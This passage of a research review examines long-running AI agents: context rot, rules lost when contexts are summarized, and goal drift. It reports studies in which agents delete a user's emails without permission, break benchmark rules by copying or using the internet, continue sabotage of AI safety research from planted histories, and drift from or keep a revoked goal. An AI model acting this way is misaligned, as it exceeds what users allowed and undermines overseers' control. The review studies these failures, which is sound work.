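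So the information had survived, but the model failed to select it. The model gave the old values more attention on failed answers than on correct ones, as would be expected if the old and current values had nearly equal attention scores. This extra attention was also a cause of the errors. When Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, they corrected 678 of 711 old-value errors in a smaller Qwen model.

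Stronger models no longer have this problem in its simple form. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o answered with one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

### Which component fails in a long job?

Most of these tests ask their questions once, at the end of a text. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separately scored each part of every step in a 400-step job. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, kept a ledger. Each message contained a record with a four-character code and two numbers. The model had to reply with a running count of records, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copied token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Repeats came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original. The model's own replies, right or wrong, stayed in its context.

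The job therefore tested duplicate recognition, which requires information from much earlier in the run; local processing, which requires only the current record; and counter tracking, which requires the previous line. Serval ran the job 20 times on each of two machines.

Duplicate recognition was the component that got worse with length. Its chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in local processing stayed near 0.4% per step, though Serval can't rule out a modest rise.

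Part of the rise in duplicate errors came from the test's design. The model missed a quarter of repeats from 150 steps back, which can't occur early in a run, but it missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late than early. The design doesn't explain why the model also began reporting new codes as repeats, since it could have made that error from the start. It did so once among 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times among 3,740 after. This looks like interference from a growing list of similar codes, though the number of steps, the length of the text and the number of stored codes all grew together.

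The result changed when Serval inserted a block of text before each new record, as a scaffold does when it adds retrieved notes or reminders. The table shows runs on one of the machines.

| Text inserted before each record | Runs with a counter error | First duplicate error, per step | Local processing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.39% | 0.77% |
| List of codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 0.19% | 0.57% |
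| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 of 20 | 0.48% | 0.58% |
| The rules, repeated | 6 of 8 | 14% | 0.69% |

The counter now failed in every run with the list of seen codes or the irrelevant text, and in six of the eight runs with the repeated rules. Once wrong, it rarely recovered. With the irrelevant text, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The list of seen codes halved the duplicate errors, as intended, but broke the counter sooner than the irrelevant text did. Length can hardly be the reason, because the blocks did not stay in the history and, at step 100, added only 400 to 800 tokens to a prompt of about 5,900.

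Serval then tested what the counter depends on. When he changed one of the model's past counts to a number 10 too high, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When he also put the true count before each later message, all 20 returned to it within two steps. The same reminder prevented errors when the irrelevant block was present. Over 200 steps, 15 of 20 runs went wrong without the reminder, none went wrong with it, and 19 went wrong with neutral text of the same length in its place. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

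Hundreds of old values in the context did not interfere with the model's count, which seems to contradict Wang and Sun. They probably didn't interfere because the model rewrote the count on every line, so the latest value was always close by and followed a simple pattern. An agent is less likely to get a value wrong when restating it at each step than when looking it up, until something disturbs the pattern.

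Serval's evidence comes from one small model that answered without thinking. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, thinking removed the effect of past errors. Larger Qwen models recognized duplicates far better, with a late error rate 28 times lower at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

### What remains with windows of a million tokens?

Models can find a single fact in a long context more reliably than they can combine many facts. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, found a single fact every time at lengths up to 28,000 tokens. It was 90% accurate at 28,000 tokens when picking out the most common words in a text, which requires evidence from throughout the text. When it had to follow a variable through six reassignments, it was only about 30% accurate by 16,000 tokens.

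In frontier models, the decline in performance as the context fills now shows up on harder tasks. GraphWalks, for example, fills the context with a network of links between random codes, and the model must trace paths through it. Agentpedia lists the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026. The scores are out of 100 and fall when the model misses codes or lists wrong ones.

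| GraphWalks task | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing paths outward, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Tracing paths outward, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a GraphWalks task that asks only which codes link directly to a given one, so it can use a context of that size. Context rot doesn't explain all of the decline on path tracing, because a longer input contains a bigger network, which, as Chroma notes, makes the problem harder.

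Other tests suggest that the difficulty of the reasoning matters more than the length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others. Several did well at 128,000 tokens or more, but scores fell sharply as the questions became harder. In the synthetic tasks the length stayed at 128,000 tokens, so extra length can't have caused the drop there. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models yes-or-no logic puzzles that needed more and more steps. All the models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were nearly perfect on puzzles with few steps. Beyond ten steps, several were close to guessing, even though their context windows were far from full.

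Guo and colleagues gave frontier models a log of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 warehouse slots (or software builds among release slots) and asked what was in one slot at the end. The log took up fewer than 70,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, and nine of its other attempts were cut off before it answered. Both got all 40 right when the final contents were written out for them.

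Guo and colleagues present this as the same failure as the old-value errors, but their own worked example points to a different cause. Opus traced a slot's contents backwards correctly through 210 moves and then misread one, which is the same compounding of small errors over dependent steps that the MD5 test measured. They note that all 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an earlier occupant of the slot, but after so many moves among 16 slots, almost any parcel would be an earlier occupant. On four trial logs, Sol went from no correct answers to four when the log included an accurate checkpoint before the last 512 operations. The models had no tools, and an agent that could run code would solve the task with a short script.

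### A text supplied at once and a text built up

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models given a long text all at once. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes such tasks from those in which the history of the work builds up step by step. An agent's context mostly builds up the second way, from its own messages and the results of commands it chose to run.

Agents could do worse than the tests predict because their context holds their own mistakes, many outdated versions of the same facts, and text on a single subject, where decoys are most common. It also holds a long record of their own actions, which they may start to copy. *Key Challenges in Context Management* cites work by Microsoft and Salesforce researchers who spread standard test problems over several turns of conversation. Performance dropped by 39% on average, and models that took a wrong turn did not recover.

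Working as an agent could also help a model do better, because it can reopen a file instead of recalling it, restate the current value of something important, or hand a long calculation to a program. In Guo and colleagues' more ordinary tests, where customers kept revising the requirements for a purchase or a schedule, four reasoning models each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 full histories. Most of the other answers were unusable or missing, not outdated choices. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks with the help of its own notes. Because millions of tokens is several times the model's context window, the claim is about the model and its notes together, and a test of a single full context can't confirm or refute it.

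## What is lost when an agent's context is summarized?

Most scaffolds use compaction to keep a long run within its context window, and the shorter text can also reduce context rot. After a compaction, the agent has only the summary and whatever it can look up again. A long run may go through dozens of compactions. If each one loses something the agent needs, coherence will fall as the run gets longer, even for a model that handles long contexts perfectly.

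### A compaction, step by step

After each step of a run, the scaffold counts the tokens in the context. Once the count passes a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the window, the scaffold interrupts the agent and asks the model to summarize the work so far. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the summary prompt asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next, along with important technical decisions and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". The scaffold then discards the history and starts a fresh context with its standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue.

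Scaffolds often keep the full transcript on disk, so they could in principle write a new summary from it at every query. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Claude Fable 5 would need about 26 minutes and $13 to turn an 800,000-token session into a 100,000-token summary. Scaffolds therefore carry each summary forward, and the next compaction summarizes it together with the work done since. A detail omitted from one summary will be missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it again. OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

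Summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they condense. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarize texts of 2,000 to 96,000 tokens. Over that range, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 tokens to about 3,000, so its length fell from 48% of the input to 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one barely changed the length. Length also varied widely when each model summarized the same 96,000 tokens ten times, with a standard deviation of 43% to 172% of the average, depending on the model. Cim and colleagues suspect that models learn in training how long a summary usually is. Their method cuts the history into blocks, summarizes them in parallel and joins the results, so that the total length grows with the history.

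*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 90% of the compaction failures in its coding and web-browsing runs to missing information. One agent was checking three candidates for a name, and its summary left out the one it had partly verified, which was the right answer. More rarely, the summary adds something false. Another agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. It had just finished the first file when the scaffold compacted its context, and the new summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent followed it and broke the code.

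Chen and colleagues catch such errors by checking each summary before the agent relies on it. The agent takes two to four more steps from its full context while the summary is being prepared. The model that runs the agent then compares those steps with the summary. If the steps depend on something that the summary lacks or contradicts, the scaffold repairs the summary. With two small open models, this raised success on coding tasks by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points. It works because most errors that surfaced did so quickly, 88% of them within three steps on the coding tasks. But the check can catch only errors that affect the next few steps, so it can miss the loss of a prohibition that may not matter until a thousand steps later.

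### Other ways to make room

Scaffolds can also remove text without rewriting it. Tool results, such as file listings and test output, fill much of an agent's context and are easy to get again. OpenCode, the open-source coding scaffold in which Salle and colleagues ran their tests, can replace old results with a placeholder while keeping a record of each call. Another option is to save the whole history to a file before summarizing and tell the model where the file is. The model can then recover anything the summary left out, but it will look only if it suspects that something is missing.

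Salle and colleagues compared both methods with plain self-summarization, in which the model that does the work also writes the summary. They also tried deleting the model's older reasoning before summarizing, and having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. The agents worked on three long benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes the code behind a machine learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program without access to the original source, and in PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a test.

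They first varied the self-summarization threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex summarized its context about 28 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. At the highest, no model averaged more than two summaries per run.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same wherever they compacted their context. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench scores were too noisy to show anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to be informative.

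GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline at about eight. One possible explanation is that newer models write better summaries and resume the task from them more easily, in which case compaction will matter less as models improve. Another is that models with million-token windows have had more practice in training at resuming from a summary. Salle and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

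The table shows how the other methods did on PaperBench, all at the 160,000-token threshold.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Clearing old tool results as well | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Saving the full history to a file as well | about the same | about the same | 0.24 |
| Deleting older reasoning first | no drop | 0.43 | no drop |
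| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | about the same | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method beat self-summarization on any benchmark by more than the margin of error. The PaperBench figures come from only three papers with two runs each, so small gaps mean little. The large gaps suggest that a method that is harmless for one model can lower another's score by 20 points.

All of these methods act at a fixed token count, which may fall in the middle of an argument. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the model choose when to compact. At regular intervals, their scaffold shows it a short list of conditions. The model should compact if it has just settled a sub-question, and carry on if it is midway through a derivation or stuck. Three open models were 4.5 to 4.9 points more accurate on search questions this way than when they compacted at 30% of the window. One of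 them, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 41.0% when it could choose when to compact but did not see the list, no better than its 41.5% with the fixed threshold. Stronger models may not need the list, but Li and colleagues did not test any.

In the same experiment, even deleting the entire history when the window was 30% full scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than never compacting. Part of that gain comes from extra room, because a run without compaction has to stop when its window is full. But the result suggests that a search agent's old context is often of little use.

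Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, remove parts of the context selectively instead of writing one big summary. Their agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and records which explorations each action relied on. When the context passes 80,000 tokens, a fixed procedure removes finished actions first, starting with the oldest, because their results are already in the files. It removes an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it, and it never removes the user's messages.

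With this method, GPT-5.4 worked through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line skills, in a single run of 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% of them on average, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh agent. A steady decline over the run would have lowered the average, so this is evidence against premise 2, the claim that coherence falls with length. But the tasks were unrelated, so the agent lost nothing by forgetting earlier ones.

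Semenov and Dorofeev also tried four connected tasks on the Linux kernel, once with their method and once with ordinary compaction. The second task built on a system call the agent had written in the first. After ordinary compaction, the agent had to explore the code again to recover details missing from its summary. With their method, the agent still had those details, though it later got stuck in a loop while configuring an emulator and a person had to step in.

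### Which instructions survive?

An agent can score well on a benchmark while breaking its rules, because the score measures whether it finished the job. ProgramBench has three rules: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. They appear once, in the user's first message, so after the context is summarized the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. Salle and colleagues had an AI judge read every summary and mark which rules it still contained. A human who labeled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with the judge. Where they differed, the judge had usually counted a rule as present when the human had not.

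The models differed widely in how many of the three rules they left out. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 per compaction, and all three 80% of the time. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 and never lost all three. These omissions occurred even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

Averaged over the models, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Some increase is expected, because nothing restores a rule once a summary has dropped it. But part of the increase probably comes from the mix of runs. Claude compacted far less often than the GPT models, so the late compactions must come mostly from the models that lose the most rules.

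To study sessions in which a person steers the agent, Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second judge from a different model family. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

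The most likely reason is that an agent can recover its goal from its own work, but not a prohibition. In the invoicing example, an agent with no memory could work out roughly what it was building from the half-finished program, its tests and the sample invoices. It could not work out from the folder of customer records that the folder is off limits. Salle and colleagues add that a model writing a summary probably looks for what it needs to continue. An agent can continue without knowing about a prohibition, but it may then break it.

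Repetition may also affect what survives summarization. A requirement comes up repeatedly while the agent works on it, but a user may mention a prohibition only once, and obeying it leaves no trace. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a constraint in several messages made it more likely to survive, though the benefit leveled off at about 30 repetitions.

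### Why one study found 17% and another 81%

On average, only 17% of constraints survived summarization in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. They wrote 15 constraints and added each to the first user message of 150 histories, each about 100,000 tokens long. The histories covered ordinary chat, work with tools and web research. A model then summarized each history, and a judge checked whether the summary still included the constraint.

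Model choice probably explains most of the gap. The summarizers in this study were mostly small or medium-sized open models, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ProgramBench, where every model had the same task and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. Model choice alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the one between the studies.

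The constraint was also less likely to survive because it sat at the very beginning, as far as possible from the request to summarize. Most of the models kept constraints better when they came later. In the tool-use histories, the best retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the history grew. Users in real sessions give instructions throughout, so some are recent when the scaffold summarizes the context.

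The way Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated long histories made the task harder still. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, and most of them usually had nothing to do with the constraint, so a summarizer could reasonably have treated it as part of a finished conversation. Retention was lowest on these histories, where even GPT-5.4-mini, which kept up to 98% of constraints in another setting, kept as few as 6.7%. But artificial histories can't fully explain the losses. The researchers also collected 126 constraints from real software issues, along with records of the agents that had worked on them, and no summarizer kept more than 28.6%.

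The kinds of constraint also differed, but that explains little of the gap. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were requirements about what to build, which summaries nearly always kept. Without them, the 81% would fall only to about 74%. The SWE-chat judge was also somewhat more lenient, since it accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while the other judge required it to be stated. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to coding sessions with a strong model, although it comes from only 44 sessions. The lower figure is the better guide to a weak model that was given an instruction only once, much earlier.

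### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had rapidly deleted emails from Yue's inbox despite instructions to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident, asking an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to review an inbox and suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30.

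The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These rates are rough, because the 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each and were not fully independent. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed an instruction that it could see.

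The evidence from stronger models is less clear. In their main text, Salle and colleagues say that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so losing rules to compaction could not have started it. Their appendix shows that this is true of Claude Opus 4.6 but not of the GPT models. The table gives the number of runs that broke a rule on two tasks. In one run per model, the judge could not tell whether the rule had survived.

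| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before the first compaction | Later, rule still in the summary | Later, rule missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The GPT models' summaries left out most rules at almost every compaction, so nearly any late violation would follow a summary with a missing rule. The timing of these violations is therefore weak evidence that summarization caused them. A fairer test compares how often agents broke rules that the latest summary had dropped with how often they broke rules it had kept. The rates were 0.6% and 0.3% of cases. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped constraints that came up again and 19% of the kept ones. Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but each difference rests on only about 30 violations and could easily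 be chance.

Salle and colleagues also rescored the runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The raw scores stayed flat as compactions accumulated, but the adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Compaction may not be the cause, because runs with more compactions are longer and give agents more opportunities to break a rule.

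Wording a constraint more firmly helps it survive summarization. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b kept 24% of plainly worded constraints and 38% of those marked as important at the start. Asking the summarizer to preserve every constraint also helped, but retention in the chat setting stayed below 40%.

Keeping constraints in a separate list works much better than relying on the summary to preserve them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copy every constraint into a list. After each compaction, the scaffold attached the list to the summary, a technique engineers often call pinning. The list held 90 to 95% of the constraints, while the summaries alone kept 1 to 12%. When a model had to choose between an answer that respected a constraint and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93 to 96% of the time with the list and about 54%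 without it, which is close to guessing. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. Pinning doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey a constraint, but it makes the agent less likely to break one because the summary left it out.

### How much loss is unavoidable?

A summary does little harm when a task needs only a small part of the history. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab in which an agent running on GPT-5 compacted its context on two benchmarks. The agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark where the answer depends on a few facts that are easy to find, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the text.

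Tirmazi and colleagues ask what even a perfect summarizer would have to lose. They model compaction as a game in which one player sees the history and writes a summary of limited length, and a second player must use only that summary to answer a question the first could not see in advance. Computer scientists have long studied this problem as one-way communication, in which Alice sends Bob a single message and Bob must use it to answer a question about what Alice knows. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does, so every known limit on messages also applies to summaries.

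How long the summary must be depends on which questions might come. If the only possible question is how many invoices the agent has converted, one number is enough. If the question could be about any item on a list, the summary has to contain nearly as much information as the list. The paper's example is an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses and must later say whether any of them is on some list of packages with security flaws. To be right about every possible list, the summary must identify the project's packages exactly, which takes at least

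N × log₂(U/N) bits

where N is the number of packages in the project and U is the number that exist. For 1,000 packages out of about 4 billion possible ones, this comes to roughly 22,000 bits, compared with 32,000 for writing the whole list down. The best possible summary would save less than a third.

The theory also distinguishes methods that rewrite the history from methods that only keep or delete parts of it. Suppose an agent must remember exactly which of 1,024 known items it has seen. A rewritten record needs 1,024 bits, one yes-or-no bit per item. The paper proves that any method that only keeps or deletes parts of the history needs 10,240 bits. Clearing tool results only deletes text, so unlike a summary it can't introduce a false statement, but it takes more room for some questions.

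Tirmazi and colleagues then tested a real system against the theory. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize them. The prompt said that later questions would only ask whether a given address was on the list. The summaries described the list in general terms, mentioning, for example, that it had many fake PayPal pages. Using these summaries, the model got 51 to 56% of the questions wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

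A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether something belongs to a set, would have erred on about a third of the questions in the same space. That space was only about 14,000 bits, or 1,800 characters. By the formula in the paper, a filter nine times as long would be wrong about 1% of the time. Much of the loss therefore occurred because the model wrote so little, a tendency that Cim and colleagues measured in smaller models. A language model might not be able to decode such a filter by reading it, but an agent could run a program to decode it.

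The proofs cover a single compaction. Each later compaction starts from the previous one's output, so repeated compactions can only lose more, but how fast the errors grow is an open problem. The theory also assumes that the agent has only its summary. An agent that keeps its package list in a file only needs to remember that the file exists. The limit therefore supports premise 3, that nothing can repair the loss, only when the information exists nowhere outside the context and is too long to fit in the summary. User constraints usually exist nowhere else, but they are short. ProgramBench's three rules fit in a few lines, so the proofs don't show that a summary must lose them.

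## Do agents drift away from the goal they were given?

Summaries usually keep an agent's goal even when they drop the rules around it, so an agent late in a long run generally still knows its goal. It may drift from that goal anyway. Drift supports premise 2, that coherence falls with length, if length alone causes it, because every long plan would then be at risk. If drift instead comes from what the agent reads or does along the way, only some long runs will drift.

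### A drift score from a share portfolio

The best-known test is the trading simulation mentioned earlier, from *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the conference version of a 2025 report by Arike, Donoway and colleagues. The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its goal, either profit or low emissions, is in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent gets new prices, reads news and email, and buys and sells shares. The messages push it toward the other goal without ordering it to change. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might hear from a pension fund that needs better returns. If the agent shifts toward that goal, it then reads articles praising its new strategy.

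The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it. Suppose an agent has $100 million to invest and puts $80 million into low-emission shares without pressure, but only $60 million under pressure. Its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the pressure did not move the agent away from its goal. The scale runs up to 1, but this agent cannot score above 0.8, because the score measures only the change from its own baseline.

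A separate score measures inaction, where an agent buys the right shares but keeps the wrong ones. If high-emission shares make up 10% of the final portfolio in the baseline run and 50% in the test run, the inaction score is 0.4.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all of them drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal", and that it should completely ignore the other one, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift therefore probably came from how the models interpreted vague instructions. A manager told only to maximize profit could reasonably conclude that many complaints about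 pollution matter too.

In a harder test, one goal was a step toward another. The agent had to invest for profit until the firm's assets reached $5 billion, notice for itself that they had, then switch to cutting emissions and sell the high-emission shares it had bought. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the longest version took up about 90,000 tokens. Drift increased as this phase got longer, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Its purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs. Its one notable lapse was a failure to sell, with an inaction score of 0.72, when the longest profit phase was combined with pressure.

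### Agents copy what they have been doing

A longer profit phase puts more text between the agent and its instructions, leaves it with a more complicated portfolio, and gives it more examples of itself chasing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to find out which of these caused the drift.

One experiment tested the effect of distance by replacing the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure. Another tested the effect of the portfolio by keeping the shares but emptying the context before the switch, and drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase.

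To test whether agents imitate their own past behavior, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. The more nonsense a model had supposedly written, the worse it did afterwards, and the models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most in the original test. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the result suggestive. The test with the emptied context is better evidence, because the agent had the same goal and shares and lacked only the record of its past behavior.

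This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their adding experiment, where models with more mistakes in their record went on to make more. It also explains why steady pressure did so little harm when the instructions were firm. An agent that starts out right can stay right by repeating itself, but it has trouble when the task requires it to stop what it has been doing.

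### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test between December 2025 and February 2026 with newer models. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from a lapse:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right shares − money in wrong shares) / total money

An agent with $70 million in the right shares and $30 million in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. For a fully invested agent, drift is the fraction of its money in the wrong shares, so it returns to zero once the agent has moved all of that money to the right ones.

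Under the original pressure, every newer model showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. Menon and colleagues then took one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had strayed from the profit goal and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters as though the history were its own. In another version, the inherited history showed GPT-4o mini failing to switch goals after a phase of 16 or 32 quarters.

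They also tested goal reversal, this time with the model's own history. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions, without announcing the change.

| Model | Inherits a run that strayed under pressure | Inherits a missed switch after 32 quarters | Own goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | recovers | recovers | adopts new goal |
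| GPT-5 mini | recovers | not consistently | adopts new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | sees the goal, pursues it poorly | not consistently | adopts new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | takes up the drift | not consistently | adopts new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | sees the goal, pursues it poorly | not consistently | usually adopts new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | takes up some drift | not consistently | keeps old goal |
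| Qwen3-235B | takes up the drift | not consistently | keeps old goal |

Only GPT-5.1 passed every test. Thinking helped in several cases, most clearly in the reversal test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept buying high-growth oil shares, while the thinking version wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and sold them. Both versions could see the new goal, but they differed in how much weight they gave to their own earlier actions.

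The pressure results for inherited runs all come from continuing a single GPT-4o mini run, so they may partly reflect peculiarities of that run. A model may also notice that the history isn't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some recent models can do this and often return to their usual behavior without mentioning it. A model's own history might therefore influence it more than an inherited one.

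Newer models can still continue bad behavior that is already in their history, though they seldom do. For *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a separate model write histories in which an agent begins to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, and none of the four started sabotage unprompted. These rates are low compared with the trading results, but developers train models to refuse sabotage and have no reason to train them to sell shares. All four models could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

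### Knowing the goal without pursuing it

When Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goal at the end of a run, their answers matched the trades they had made. Agents that had drifted usually described a mixture of the two goals, and under pressure some named the wrong one.

The newer models more often stated the right goal but failed to act on it. In one run of the switching test, Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that it had entered the profit phase and called two weak low-emission shares "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them, citing "no explicit sell orders", although its instructions covered existing holdings.

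Clearer instructions fixed this for one model, GPT-5 mini. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, it struggled when the prompt did not mention existing holdings but recovered consistently when it did. The other models changed little. Menon and colleagues suggest that ambiguity explains some of the drift, though they add that a model might also interpret a vague goal to suit its existing preferences.

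They also checked whether the models that resist drift are simply those that rank the system prompt above other messages. They put one goal in the system prompt and had the user ask for the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it had drifted in nearly every inheritance test. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, yet handled the reversal test perfectly. So a short test of obedience poorly predicts how a model will behave late in a long run.

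### Which way do agents drift?

Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room. The agent orders the queue and must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however sick they are. Warnings, complaints and the deaths of critical patients put pressure on the agent. They measure drift as the fraction of possible insurance-ordering mistakes that appear in the queue.

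Most newer models followed this rule through 45 steps, and most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, including several that had failed to do so in the trading test. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The exceptions under ordinary pressure were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been steady in the trading version. The score measures how far an agent departs from its instruction, whatever the instruction is. A low score isn't always good, because an agent that drifts in this test moves the sickest patients to the front.

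Models seem to drift more easily toward values they already hold. Arike and colleagues noticed that emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, the team behind the emergency-room test, then studied this in coding in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They gave agents twelve programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favored one value over another. For example, the instruction might be to save time in a payment system by reusing an earlier login check. The code contained comments in favor of the opposite, in this case checking the login again before every sensitive operation.

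In that test, an AI judge that counted only deliberate violations found none by GPT-5 mini at the first task, but by the ninth it found a violation in every one of the ten runs. When the instruction was to favor security and the comments contained arguments for speed, GPT-5 mini barely drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted from some other instructions, but also mainly toward security and privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, stopped anonymizing personal data when the comments included complaints that anonymization made the company's models less accurate.

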